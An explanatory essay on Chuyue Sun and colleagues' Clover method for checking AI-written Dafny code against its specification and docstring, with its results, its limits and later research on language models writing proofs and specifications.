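# Chuyue Sun on formal verification as a way to trust AI-written code

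## Sun's argument that AI-written code should come with a specification

Chuyue Sun and her co-authors argue that an AI system that writes a program should also write a specification for it, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do. Software tools can then try to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. This method, called formal verification, dates from the 1960s and has always taken a great deal of expert time, much of it spent writing the specification. Sun and her co-authors want large language models, the systems behind today's coding assistants, to write the specifications.

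Sun, who also goes by Livia, is a doctoral student at Stanford University, where Clark Barrett advises her. She took her first degree at MIT, where she worked in Adam Chlipala's programming languages and verification group. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), short for Closed-Loop Verifiable Code Generation, sets out the argument in full. A revised version (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) appeared under the same title at a symposium on AI verification. A Stanford AI Lab blog post and a talk abstract, both also titled *Clover*, repeat the case in brief. Ying Sheng contributed equally to the paper, and Oded Padon and Barrett were also co-authors, so the argument belongs to all four. In *ClassInvGen*, Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025) later used language models to write specifications for C++ classes.

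### How a program proof works

The paper's running example is a function that finds the largest number in an array, which is a numbered list of values. The authors wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lightly rewritten, with comments added after the double slashes, it looks like this:

```
// Return the largest number in an array
method maxArray(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
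  // the array is not empty
  requires a.Length > 0
  // m is one of the elements
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m
  // no element is larger than m
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;  // how many elements are done
  while i < a.Length
    // m is the largest of the first i elements
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == m
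    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The top line is the docstring, a plain-language description of what the function does. The `requires` line is the precondition. The caller must pass an array with at least one element, because an empty array has no largest element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the function finishes. The `exists` line requires the answer `m` to equal some element of the array. Without it, a function could return the maximum plus one and still meet the specification. The `forall` line requires `m` to be at least as large as every element, so a function can't just return `a[0]` every time. Sun and her co-authors call such conditions, written beside the code, annotations.

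The loop is harder, since Dafny cannot try every possible array. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant amounts to "`m` is the largest of the first `i` elements". Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, so the statement holds. Each pass compares `m` with the next element, keeps the larger and increases `i` by one, so the statement still holds. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the array, so `m` is the largest element in the whole array, as the postconditions require. Dafny turns these steps into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide automatically whether formulas about numbers and arrays always hold. For `maxArray`, the proof succeeds without human help.

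### The premises

Sun and her co-authors start from the claim that nobody has a trustworthy way to tell whether generated code is correct. They cited Liu and colleagues (2023), who had added 80 times more tests to two standard sets of programming exercises and shown that the original tests were too few. Those exercises were single functions, but in *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real Python projects. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked coding agents. Of these, 2,184 failed, about one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. One job required the program to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

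More testing caught these errors, so the result is not an argument against testing itself. But Yu and colleagues built their tests around a known correct patch for each job, which a developer asking for new code doesn't have.

The usual safeguard is a person who reads the code. The authors call this "better than nothing" but say it limits how far code generation can scale; the post from Stanford AI Lab calls it expensive and inefficient. Figures from 2026 support these objections. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to popular repositories. About 61 percent had no recorded review. People took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350 (16 percent), and agents alone reviewed another 7,625. Maintainers may have read some changes without leaving a comment, so the human share is probably somewhat higher.

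The authors also doubted people's judgment. They cited a study of 47 people by Perry and colleagues (2022), in which those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overrate its security. Newer studies support the second finding better than the first. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 developers a web programming task with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The groups averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 on a security scale from 0 to 5, so those with AI scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

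Developers remain overconfident about the security of their code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professional developers write security code with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot made the code work better but did not significantly change how securely it used the security APIs. Many participants did not notice that their finished code was insecure, although the researchers had told them that security would count. Only two mentioned security in their prompts. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

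Jost's unaided group also did badly, which suggests that code needs a mechanical check whoever writes it. Both experiments had human participants, but agents that work alone can copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), the security pass rates of five models fell by 25 to 49 percent when similar code elsewhere in the repository was insecure.

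Formal verification could supply the missing check. Sun and her co-authors divide it into three steps: build a mathematical model of the program, specify what the program should do, and prove that the model meets the specification. For code, existing tools build the model automatically and can often prove that it meets the specification. The obstacle is the specification itself, because writing one that is free of contradictions and captures the intended behaviour has traditionally required an expert.

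The paper's main hypothesis is that language models can write the specification and the other material a proof requires without losing rigour, because a formal tool still checks the code against what the model wrote. If a model proposes a false loop invariant for `maxArray`, such as that `m` is already the largest of the first `i + 1` elements, the proof fails. Such a mistake wastes time, but it cannot make Dafny accept an incorrect program.

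A mistake in the postconditions, however, can go undetected. If the model omits the requirement that `m` equal some element, Dafny will approve a function that returns the maximum plus one, and the proof will be valid. So the hypothesis is right about the link between code and specification, but it leaves open whether the specification matches what the user wanted. This is why Clover also compares the annotations and the code with the docstring, in a set of six checks.

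They end by predicting that as models and formal tools steadily improve, fully automatic generation of verified code should become feasible, and generated code could become more reliable than code people write. Most programmers never prove anything about their own code, so the prediction about reliability is less bold than it may seem.

### The case for tests and human review

Testing is much less demanding than formal verification. Lahiri (2026) makes a strong case for it in *Intent Formalization*. Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher who co-wrote *ClassInvGen* with Sun, does not oppose proofs. Tests work today in Python, Java, C++ and any other mainstream language, while Dafny is a separate language. Tests also don't need a full specification, because each one gives only one input and the expected output.

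Tests can also expose a misunderstood request. Lahiri's example is the instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would return 1, 2, 3, 4 and another would drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. A model that picked the wrong reading and wrote both the code and the specification from it could prove that the two match, even though the program isn't what the user wanted. A user who sees one worked example can settle the question in seconds. TiCoder, a research tool, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user to accept or reject the result. In a small trial on benchmark problems, it helped 15 professional developers judge AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time, up from 40 percent.

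Formulas are harder to judge by eye. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbade repeats, so an empty result would always satisfy it. An automated comparison with concrete test cases revealed this flaw.

Some testing now comes close to specification. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python package, infers general properties its functions should have, and tests each property on many generated inputs. Across 100 packages it produced 984 bug reports at about $5.56 each, and the researchers judged 56 percent of a sample of 50 to be real bugs. In NumPy, a numerical library with more than 500 million downloads a month, the agent found that a function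 that should only return non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers merged a fix. The agent had no complete specification, so it sometimes guessed wrong about intent. It reported that a function for computing the date of Easter gave days other than Sunday, but the maintainers answered that this was intended because calendar systems differ.

Human reviewers can notice things that nobody thought to specify. Sun and her co-authors concede that annotations can require an array to be sorted but cannot easily restrict how the program sorts it, and Clover does not check speed. Reviewers also discuss the code with each other, which can reveal that a request was misread. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that people exchange 11.8 percent more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code, while 85 to 87 percent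 of reviews started by AI agents end after the first comment.

The best reply on the authors' side is that verification can cover cases a tester might not think of. Suppose a programmer set `m` to 0 at the start of `maxArray` and then looped over the whole array. The function would pass every test on positive numbers but return 0 for an array of negative ones. Dafny would reject it because 0 might not be in the array. A careful tester would catch the error too (the authors' five test inputs for the function include an all-negative array), but only by thinking of the case beforehand.

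In an appendix on limitations, Sun and colleagues discuss unit tests, which are small tests of individual functions. They say these tests give a quick sanity check and suggest adding them to Clover as a possible improvement. But they object that good tests can be harder to generate than annotations, that users may lose confidence in tests they cannot understand, and that tests give weaker assurance. They add that to write a good test, a model must partly predict a program's output, and that models could not yet follow long computations.

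This last objection is weaker now, because the agent that Maaz and colleagues built does not have to predict an output. It states a property, runs the code and looks for a violation. The worry about opaque tests is also doubtful, given how well TiCoder's users did with examples and how the experts fared with a formula. The objection that tests give weaker assurance still holds.

The difficulty of scaling human code review does not by itself justify proofs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes the same problem and adds that reviews of agent-written code turn into rubber stamps, but it proposes a second agent as the reviewer, with people stepping in when an agent is unsure or a change is risky. The case for specifications also depends on a proof being better evidence than another model's opinion. This is true for the behaviour that a specification covers, but an agent reviewer may be more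 useful for everything else.

### How the claim changed between versions

In the 2023 abstract, Sun and colleagues wrote that Clover "reduces correctness checking to the more accessible problem of consistency checking", where consistency means that code, annotations and docstring agree with one another. In the abstract they published in 2024, they claimed more modestly that consistency checking provides "a strong filter for incorrect code". They may have seen this as a change of emphasis, since they had already used the word "filter" in the body of the 2023 text and still wrote of reducing correctness to consistency in the conclusion of their final preprint.

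Checking consistency does not reduce the problem of correctness in the computer science sense, which would require that a solution to the first also solve the second. The appendix gives a counterexample in which the docstring, the annotations and the code all miss the same edge case, so Clover cannot detect the error. Sun and the other authors expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments. Clover can still be useful as a filter even if it misses some errors.

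The published version also adds the assumption that a precise plain-language description of the desired behaviour already exists. In the 2023 version, a model could write the docstring along with everything else, and passing the checks was supposed to show that the docstring accurately reflected the code. In the 2024 version, the description comes first, and the code and annotations have to agree with it. This is better because the code is checked against a description from the user rather than only against other text the model wrote. Three texts that a model wrote together can agree perfectly and still have little to do with what the user asked for.

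This approach gives the user more work. Clover requires the description to determine a single result for every input, which "remove duplicates" does not do, and Lahiri treats plain-language requests as inherently incomplete. Someone has to find and resolve any ambiguity before the checks can begin.

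## How Clover checks code, and what its experiments found

Clover tests whether a docstring, a set of annotations and some code agree with each other, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them. All three must specify exactly one result for each permitted input. Sun and colleagues treat loop invariants as part of the code, so Clover's annotations are just the preconditions and postconditions.

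Clover compares each pair of parts in both directions, which makes six consistency checks, and a program has to pass all of them. One is the ordinary Dafny proof. The other five are reconstruction tests, in which GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) rebuilds one part from another without seeing the original, and Clover compares the result with the original.

### The six checks on `maxArray`

1. Code against annotations. Dafny tries to prove that the code meets its annotations. For `maxArray` it succeeds.
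2. Annotations to code. GPT-4 receives the annotations and the function's first line, with the name `maxArray` changed to `foo` so that it gives nothing away, and writes new code. If Dafny reports errors, GPT-4 sees them and tries again, up to three times in all. Clover then runs the old and new code on five test inputs and compares the outputs. GPT-4's version of `maxArray` began its loop one element earlier than the original, which wastes a comparison but changes no result.
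3. Annotations to docstring. GPT-4 describes the annotations in plain language, three times over. In a separate call, with no record of the first, GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether a description matches the original docstring. One yes is enough.
4. Docstring to annotations. GPT-4 writes annotations from the docstring. The prompt asks for the weakest preconditions and strongest postconditions, so that there is one right answer to aim at. Dafny then tries to prove that the old and new versions are logically equivalent. GPT-4 wrote `a.Length > 0` where the authors had `a.Length >= 1`, and Dafny proved that these mean the same.
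5. Code to docstring. GPT-4 describes the code, then compares the description with the original docstring. Clover first copies the preconditions into the code as assertions, because GPT-4 might not otherwise know that the array can't be empty.
6. Docstring to code. GPT-4 writes code from the docstring, and Clover compares outputs on the same five inputs. This time GPT-4 sees only compiler errors, since messages from a failed proof could leak information from the annotations.

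Only the proof and Dafny's comparison of annotations are exact, but they can still reject something correct. For a function that tests whether an element appears exactly once in an array, GPT-4 wrote a valid postcondition in a different form from the original, and Dafny could not prove the two equivalent.

The five test inputs are a less rigorous check. For `maxArray` they are the numbers 1 to 5, the numbers −1 to −5, three zeros, the pair 5 and 10, and a single 99. The largest number is always at one end, so a function that returned the larger of the first and last elements would pass. Sun and co-authors call this comparison imprecise but think it is good enough for programs this simple.

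GPT-4's comparison of docstrings is the weakest of the three methods. According to the Clover paper, it catches contradictions but often overlooks information that only one docstring contains. *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark paper that Sun co-wrote, makes the same point. It counts a program as solved once Dafny verifies it with the given specification unchanged, without using the full set of Clover checks.

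### What a proof alone would miss

If the specification of `maxArray` omits the postcondition that `m` must equal some element of the array, it permits wrong answers such as the maximum plus one. Dafny does not detect this gap because the original code met both postconditions, so it still meets the remaining one.

When the code and docstring are still right, three of Clover's checks could catch the missing postcondition. The docstring-to-annotations check is the most dependable. GPT-4 should turn "return the largest number in an array" into both postconditions. Dafny cannot prove that those two are equivalent to the one that remains, because a result of the maximum plus one satisfies the remaining postcondition but not both.

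Sun and her coauthors added the annotations-to-code check to catch trivial annotations, but it is less reliable here. Given "at least as large as every element", GPT-4 may infer that the maximum is intended and write the correct function. The outputs then agree, so the check passes even though the annotations are too weak. The annotations-to-docstring check depends on GPT-4 detecting omissions, which it often fails to do. When Sun and her coauthors tested a `maxArray` with weakened annotations, the first two of these checks rejected it, but GPT-4's docstring comparison accepted it.

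People leave the same kind of gap. MBPP-DFY-50 is a set of 50 Python exercises that other researchers translated into Dafny by hand. One function should report whether one sequence occurs inside another, but its postcondition is true whatever the function does. As printed in the Clover paper, the code returns false for every input. Dafny still verifies the function, but Clover rejected it.

### Results on CloverBench

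For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues wrote CloverBench, a set of 60 small, textbook-style Dafny programs, each a single function with no helpers. In results published in 2023 and 2024, Clover with GPT-4 accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75 percent) when it ran each check once. When it ran each check ten times and counted one success as a pass, it accepted 52 (87 percent).

Most of the failures came from GPT-4's poor command of Dafny. On its first try it nearly always left out a clause that Dafny requires when a function reads an array, and it followed punctuation rules that Dafny had dropped. With CodeLlama-34b, an open model, only 2 of the 60 programs passed. These failures were due more to the models of the time than to the method, and later models are much better at Dafny. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the proofs for 92.7 percent of the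 programs in DafnyBench. In *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in the missing proof steps for 97.43 percent of Clover's own programs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for all of them. That task starts from finished code and specifications, though, so it doesn't test whether the three parts agree.

To test the more important question of how often Clover accepts something wrong, Sun and colleagues made four altered versions of each program, 240 in all. (An earlier set, described in their Stanford post, had three per program.) All 240 still pass Dafny's proof, so a system that relied on Dafny alone would accept them. Clover accepted none, whether it had one attempt per check or ten.

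The table gives the number of programs, out of 60, that each check rejected in all ten attempts.

| Check | Correct version | Docstring altered | Annotations weakened | Docstring and annotations weakened | Code and annotations altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotations to code | 3 | 3 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| Annotations to docstring | 0 | 34 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
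| Docstring to annotations | 7 | 54 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Code to docstring | 0 | 54 | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| Docstring to code | 4 | 37 | 4 | 18 | 55 |
| All six together | 8 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The docstring-to-annotations check rejected 204 of the 240. It combines a fresh reading of the docstring with an exact comparison, so it exposes omissions in the annotations. It did worst when the researchers had weakened the docstring and the annotations together, as one would expect, since the two still agreed.

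For 16 of the 60 programs in that category, the code-to-docstring check was the only one that failed. That check depends on GPT-4 detecting a difference between two pieces of prose. If GPT-4 had missed the difference in even one of ten attempts, Clover would have accepted the program.

Clover rejected the correct versions of eight programs, so its rejection of their 32 altered versions is poor evidence that it can tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

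Clover made no false acceptances in 240 trials, but its true rate could still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which is 1.25 percent for 240 trials. The four alterations of each program are not independent, though, and counting each program once raises the limit to 5 percent. Even this limit holds only for programs and errors like those in CloverBench. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to detect, because Sun and co-authors chose alterations that Dafny could not catch.

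GPT-4 had probably seen programs similar to the test examples before. Sun's team wrote the examples themselves, and little Dafny code exists for a model to train on, but they acknowledge that GPT-4 may well have seen the same functions in other languages. They noticed that it could sometimes write the right code from an incomplete docstring or incomplete annotations, and that a descriptive function name alone could reveal the task, so they replaced the names with generic ones. The problem remains, because a model that recognises a maximum function can still fill in whatever the annotations leave out. Familiar textbook tasks could therefore raise the acceptance rate for correct programs and also hide weak annotations, so unfamiliar functions would make a better test.

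The reference programs may also have gaps in their annotations. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) used Dafny to test whether a program's annotations permit only the output that its code produces, as Clover assumes. Dafny proved this for 61.29 percent of CloverBench. Some of the remaining programs may have annotations that are too loose, while for others Dafny may have failed to find a proof.

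### GPT-4's own mistakes and other people's programs

Sun and co-authors also asked GPT-4 to produce the parts that Clover checks. Given the annotations, it wrote correct code for 53 of the 60 programs under the most favourable conditions, with three tries, feedback from Dafny and the docstring as an extra hint. Writing annotations from code was harder, partly because GPT-4 also had to supply the loop invariants. It wrote correct annotations for 28 programs in one try and 41 in three.

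In the experiment closest to Clover's intended use, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the annotations from the docstring alone. It succeeded on 24 of the 60 tasks at the first try and on 41 within 20 independent tries. Clover accepted at least one correct answer for 39 of those 41, and it never accepted a wrong one. A user could therefore have generated 20 candidates for each task, kept those Clover accepted, and had correct programs for 39 tasks without reading any code.

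The paper's detailed counts add up to 1,200 attempts, of which 548 were correct. Clover accepted 490 of the correct attempts and none of the 652 wrong ones. These errors are more natural than the altered versions, since GPT-4 made them while attempting the task. But many of the wrong attempts may have failed to compile or failed the proof, and Dafny alone would have caught those. Attempts at the same task also tend to go wrong in the same way, and 380 of the 652 came from 19 programs that GPT-4 never solved.

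The authors tested Clover on MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 programs they had not written. Clover could not handle 17 of them: 15 relied on auxiliary functions or predicates, and two had docstrings too vague to determine a single result. It accepted 24 of the remaining 33 and rejected nine. The authors inspected the nine rejected programs and concluded that six were wrong and three were correct.

"Wrong" here usually meant that the parts disagreed, not that the code would misbehave. In four of the six, the precondition was narrower than the docstring. One function for testing whether an array is sorted, for example, refused empty arrays that its docstring allowed. The other two had postconditions that ruled out too little: the sequence function that always returns false, and a test for perfect squares. For a "false" answer, the second one only guaranteed that no square smaller than the number was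 equal to it, which is true of every number. (The paper's text puts five programs in the first group and one in the second, but the printed programs divide four to two.)

Zeng and colleagues later examined the same 50 programs and found more weak specifications. One belonged to a program that Sun and colleagues had counted as wrongly rejected, so Clover may have been right to reject it. Another belonged to a program that Clover had accepted, but it was considered weak only because its postconditions did not require the array to keep its length, and a Dafny array's length cannot change anyway.

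A smaller trial used Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against annotations. The authors rewrote 41 programs for it and included a few syntax examples in each prompt because Verus was new. Clover accepted 32 programs with one attempt per check and 36 with ten. They tested only correct programs, so the trial suggests that the method can work in another language but doesn't show how often Clover would accept incorrect programs there.

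### A theorem about a single check

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a reconstruction test should work. Take a docstring *x* and annotations *y*. A model rebuilds the annotations from *x*, and the pair passes if the result is equivalent to *y*. The model may produce something different on each try, so the theorem groups together all the outputs that mean the same. The group that the model produces most often is, in effect, its usual reading of *x*. The theorem then needs five quantities:

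- *c*₁ is the probability that *y* matches the model's usual reading when *x* and *y* really agree. It should be close to 1.
- *c*₀ is the same probability when *x* and *y* disagree. It should be close to 0.
- *l* is a lower limit on how often the model produces its usual reading.
- *u* is an upper limit on how often it produces any other particular reading.
- *p*_c is the probability that these limits hold for the pair in question.

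Let *A* be the probability that a consistent pair passes and *R* the probability that an inconsistent pair passes. Theorem 3 of the paper states:

*A* ≥ *l* · *p*_c · *c*₁

*R* ≤ *c*₀ + (1 − *c*₀)(1 − *p*_c) + (1 − *c*₀) · *p*_c · *u*

A consistent pair passes if *y* matches the usual reading, the limit holds and the model produces that reading on this try. An inconsistent pair can pass in three ways, one for each term in the second line. The model's usual reading may match the wrong annotations. The limits may fail, in which case the proof counts the pair as passing, which is the worst case. Or the limits may hold and the model may produce an unusual reading that matches.

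As an illustration, suppose *l* = 0.3, *p*_c = 0.95, *c*₁ = 0.95, *u* = 0.01 and *c*₀ = 0.02. A correct pair passes with probability at least 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.27. A wrong pair passes with probability at most 0.02 + 0.049 + 0.009, or about 0.08.

A guaranteed pass rate of 27 percent is too low to be useful, so Clover repeats each check. With ten independent attempts, the chance of producing the usual reading at least once rises from 0.3 to about 0.97, and the chance of producing the one unusual reading that matches rises from 0.01 to about 0.10. The guaranteed pass rate for a correct pair rises to about 0.88, while the maximum for a wrong pair doubles to about 0.16, which leaves a much wider gap between them.

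In the experiments, allowing more attempts let more wrong pairs through. For 60 programs, the authors altered the code and annotations but kept the original docstring. The annotations-to-docstring check rejected 42 of these with one attempt and only 27 with ten. Even with one attempt, 30 percent of the wrong pairs passed, far more than the 8 percent in the example. The theorem assumes a perfect way to compare the rebuilt part with the original, and GPT-4's comparison of docstrings was not close to that.

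The Clover paper does not extend the theorem to all six checks, because the checks are not independent. If they were, Clover would be expected to accept 59 percent of correct programs, the product of the six single-attempt pass rates. It accepted 75 percent, since a program that is easy for one check tends to be easy for the others. A wrong program could also pass several checks because of a single repeated mistake. GPT-4 takes part in five of the six checks, and if it misreads a docstring in one, it may well misread it the same way in the next. Multiplying six small error rates would therefore underestimate how often Clover accepts wrong programs.

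## Whether AI can write proofs and specifications for real software

Clover needs a language model to write annotations and invariants that let a proof succeed, and a specification that matches the user's intent. Models have become far better at proofs since 2023. Whether a specification matches intent is harder to measure, and specifications that pass a verifier are still often too loose.

### From single functions to data structures

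When Sun and nine co-authors released DafnyBench in 2024, proofs were still a serious obstacle. They removed the proof hints, such as loop invariants, from more than 750 Dafny programs and asked models to restore them. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on about 68 percent, and results worsened as programs grew longer and needed more hints. In 2026, AxDafny reached 92.7 percent on the same benchmark.

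*ClassInvGen*, a 2025 paper, used a model to write specifications called class invariants. A class invariant is a condition that every object of a given kind must satisfy, for example that a list's recorded length equals the number of items in it. The model wrote the invariants as ordinary C++ code, together with test inputs that could expose false ones. This worked better than using the model alone, and better than Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from recorded runs of a program. Passing the tests doesn't prove that an invariant is true, because it may fail on other inputs.

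Later that year, in *VeriStruct*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) went back to proofs and took on whole data structures in Rust. A person supplies working code and a set of unit tests. The system, also named VeriStruct, adds everything Verus needs for a proof and leaves the code and tests unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a ring buffer, which stores items in a fixed array and wraps round to the start when it reaches the end. Two positions, the head and the tail, mark where the stored items begin and end. VeriStruct works through these steps:

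1. **Plan.** The model reads the code and decides which of the next four steps it needs. The ring buffer needs them all.
2. **View.** The model describes the contents in mathematical terms. If a buffer has four slots, numbered from 0, with its head at 3 and its tail at 1, it holds the items in slots 3 and 0, in that order. The view is that list plus the capacity, so later specifications can refer to "the end of the list" without any arithmetic on positions. The model's first attempt sometimes just copies the program's own variables, and a further prompt then asks for something more abstract.
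3. **Type invariant.** The model states what must be true of every ring buffer: the head and tail are valid slots, and the array has at least one.
4. **Specifications.** The model writes preconditions and postconditions for the functions.
5. **Proof hints.** It adds loop invariants and other intermediate facts.
6. **Repair.** Verus checks the result. VeriStruct matches each error message to a prompt written for that kind of error, and the model tries again, for up to five rounds.

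Each time VeriStruct calls the model to write or repair annotations, it generates three versions and keeps the one that lets Verus prove the most functions.

VeriStruct has no docstring to compare with, so the unit tests represent the user's intent. Verus has to prove the tests' assertions from the specifications. Suppose a test removes an item and asserts that it is 7, the first item added. If the removal function's postcondition guarantees only that the buffer gets shorter, Verus cannot prove the assertion, and the repair prompt tells the model to strengthen the postcondition. The Clover paper's appendix had suggested adding unit tests, and this is a good way to use them. A specification can still be too weak in situations the tests don't cover.

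With OpenAI's o1, VeriStruct fully verified ten of eleven modules and 128 of 129 functions, including test functions. Prompting o1 repeatedly without VeriStruct's separate steps verified 52 functions. Claude Code, a general coding agent, verified 102 using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one module, VeriStruct produced a simpler view than human experts had, treating a bitmap as one row of bits instead of a grid of 64-bit blocks. But the modules were small, with 5 to 21 functions each, and the figure of 128 counts functions whose proofs Verus accepted. Apart from the tests, it doesn't measure whether the specifications match the intended behavior.

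### Larger systems

AI agents can also write many of the proofs for larger systems when people have already written the specifications. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had verified with Verus. They gave agents the specifications and had them write the proofs. The best agent completed over 80 percent of these tasks, and over 90 percent of a separate set that human experts had not yet finished.

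In a large code base, a proof may depend on definitions and earlier results scattered over many files. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers this material before the model starts. The tool completed 51.0 percent of tasks on three repository-level benchmarks, compared with 4.5 percent for repeated prompting. It also proved 23 functions in the memory manager of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust, and the kernel's developers accepted the proofs. Here too, the specifications were already in the repository, but some were wrong and people had to repair them.

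In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified all of xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, with the help of Claude Code. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and the project took 102 days, including the time to build its framework. By comparison, the seL4 kernel took roughly twenty person-years to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The work on xv6 exposed 11 bugs, some of which would have crashed the kernel. Rocq, a proof-checking program, checks the proof mechanically, so nobody has to read it. The two researchers still had to lay out the plan and took a large part in designing the specifications, and their prompts came to about three times the length of their paper.

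Proof benchmarks are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that on 100 software proofs in Lean, another proof language and checker, agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. The main xv6 theorem, for example, covers what the user sees on the console. After someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out themselves and suggest running the kernel to see that it does print.

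### A mistake that all three parts share

Clover compares three descriptions of a program with each other, so a mistake that appears in all three can get through. Here is a small example in Dafny:

```
// Report whether a year is a leap year,
// that is, whether it is divisible by 4
method isLeapYear(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap <==> year % 4 == 0
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

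Dafny proves this immediately. A model given only the annotation will write code that tests for divisibility by 4, and a model given only the docstring will produce the same annotation and code. All six checks can pass even though the program wrongly returns true for 1900. That was not a leap year, because the Gregorian calendar skips century years unless they are divisible by 400.

Clover might catch this mistake by luck. The docstring mentions leap years, so a model that knows the calendar could write the full rule into its annotations, and Dafny would then fail to prove them equivalent to the originals. That wouldn't help with a company's refund policy, or any other rule the model had never seen.

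Sun and colleagues expected shared errors like this one to be rare, but such errors had little chance of appearing in their main experiments. They had checked the original docstrings by hand. When they made altered versions of each program, they left out the category in which all three parts change, partly because they weren't sure how meaningful it would be.

A shared error can start with a wrong description from the user, as in the leap-year case, and comparing anything with that description won't reveal it. It can also start with a model that misreads a correct description the same way every time. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to such misreadings because they measure how often a specification doesn't match the description.

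### How often specifications miss the intent

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could write preconditions and postconditions in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The researchers compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects an input and output, and ran it on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. The average problem had more than 230 test cases, including invalid inputs and wrong answers that a good specification must reject.

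Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8 percent of its specifications passing every test, compared with 57.8 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Many of Codex's specifications were too loose, because it would have scored 77 percent if the tests had not included invalid inputs and wrong answers that a specification should reject. The paper gives the example of a function that should find the first 20 in the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The correct answer is position 1 (counting from 0), but a specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would also accept position 3.

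Agarwal's team found that Codex had written correct Python solutions to 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. This is encouraging for Clover because it means a model that gets the specification wrong often still gets the code right. The proof will then fail and reveal the problem if the specification forbids a correct answer. But if the specification is too loose, the proof will succeed, and Clover's other checks have to catch the error.

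Those other checks rely on a model's judgement, which is still unreliable. When Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty specifications, it passed 49, about a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues list Clover among the methods that depend on such judgements, which is accurate for its docstring comparisons but not for its proof or its comparison of annotations. Their own test is much more demanding than Clover's five inputs per program, but it needs many known right and wrong answers, which new software doesn't have.

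Models do better on simpler tasks. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short functions in Lean. For each function, an agent writes a specification from a plain-language description and tries to prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. Over three rounds of prompts, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the functions (159) but proved equivalence for only 41.6 percent (67).

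Most of the gap came from the references. The audit found errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Another 80 functions had sound references, and the agent matched 65 of those, or 81.3 percent. In 13 of the other 15 cases, the description was ambiguous and the agent had chosen a different reading from the reference. The 98.8 percent figure is less certain than the 81.3 percent because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected the best agent's reasoning.

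Clover's most dependable check also compares new annotations with existing ones, so it too would reject a valid specification based on a different reading. Sun and her co-authors avoid this by requiring a description that allows only one result. The 13 mismatches suggest that even short exercises often fail to meet that requirement. The audit also supports Clover's point that a proof alone is not enough, since the Claude agent proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references.

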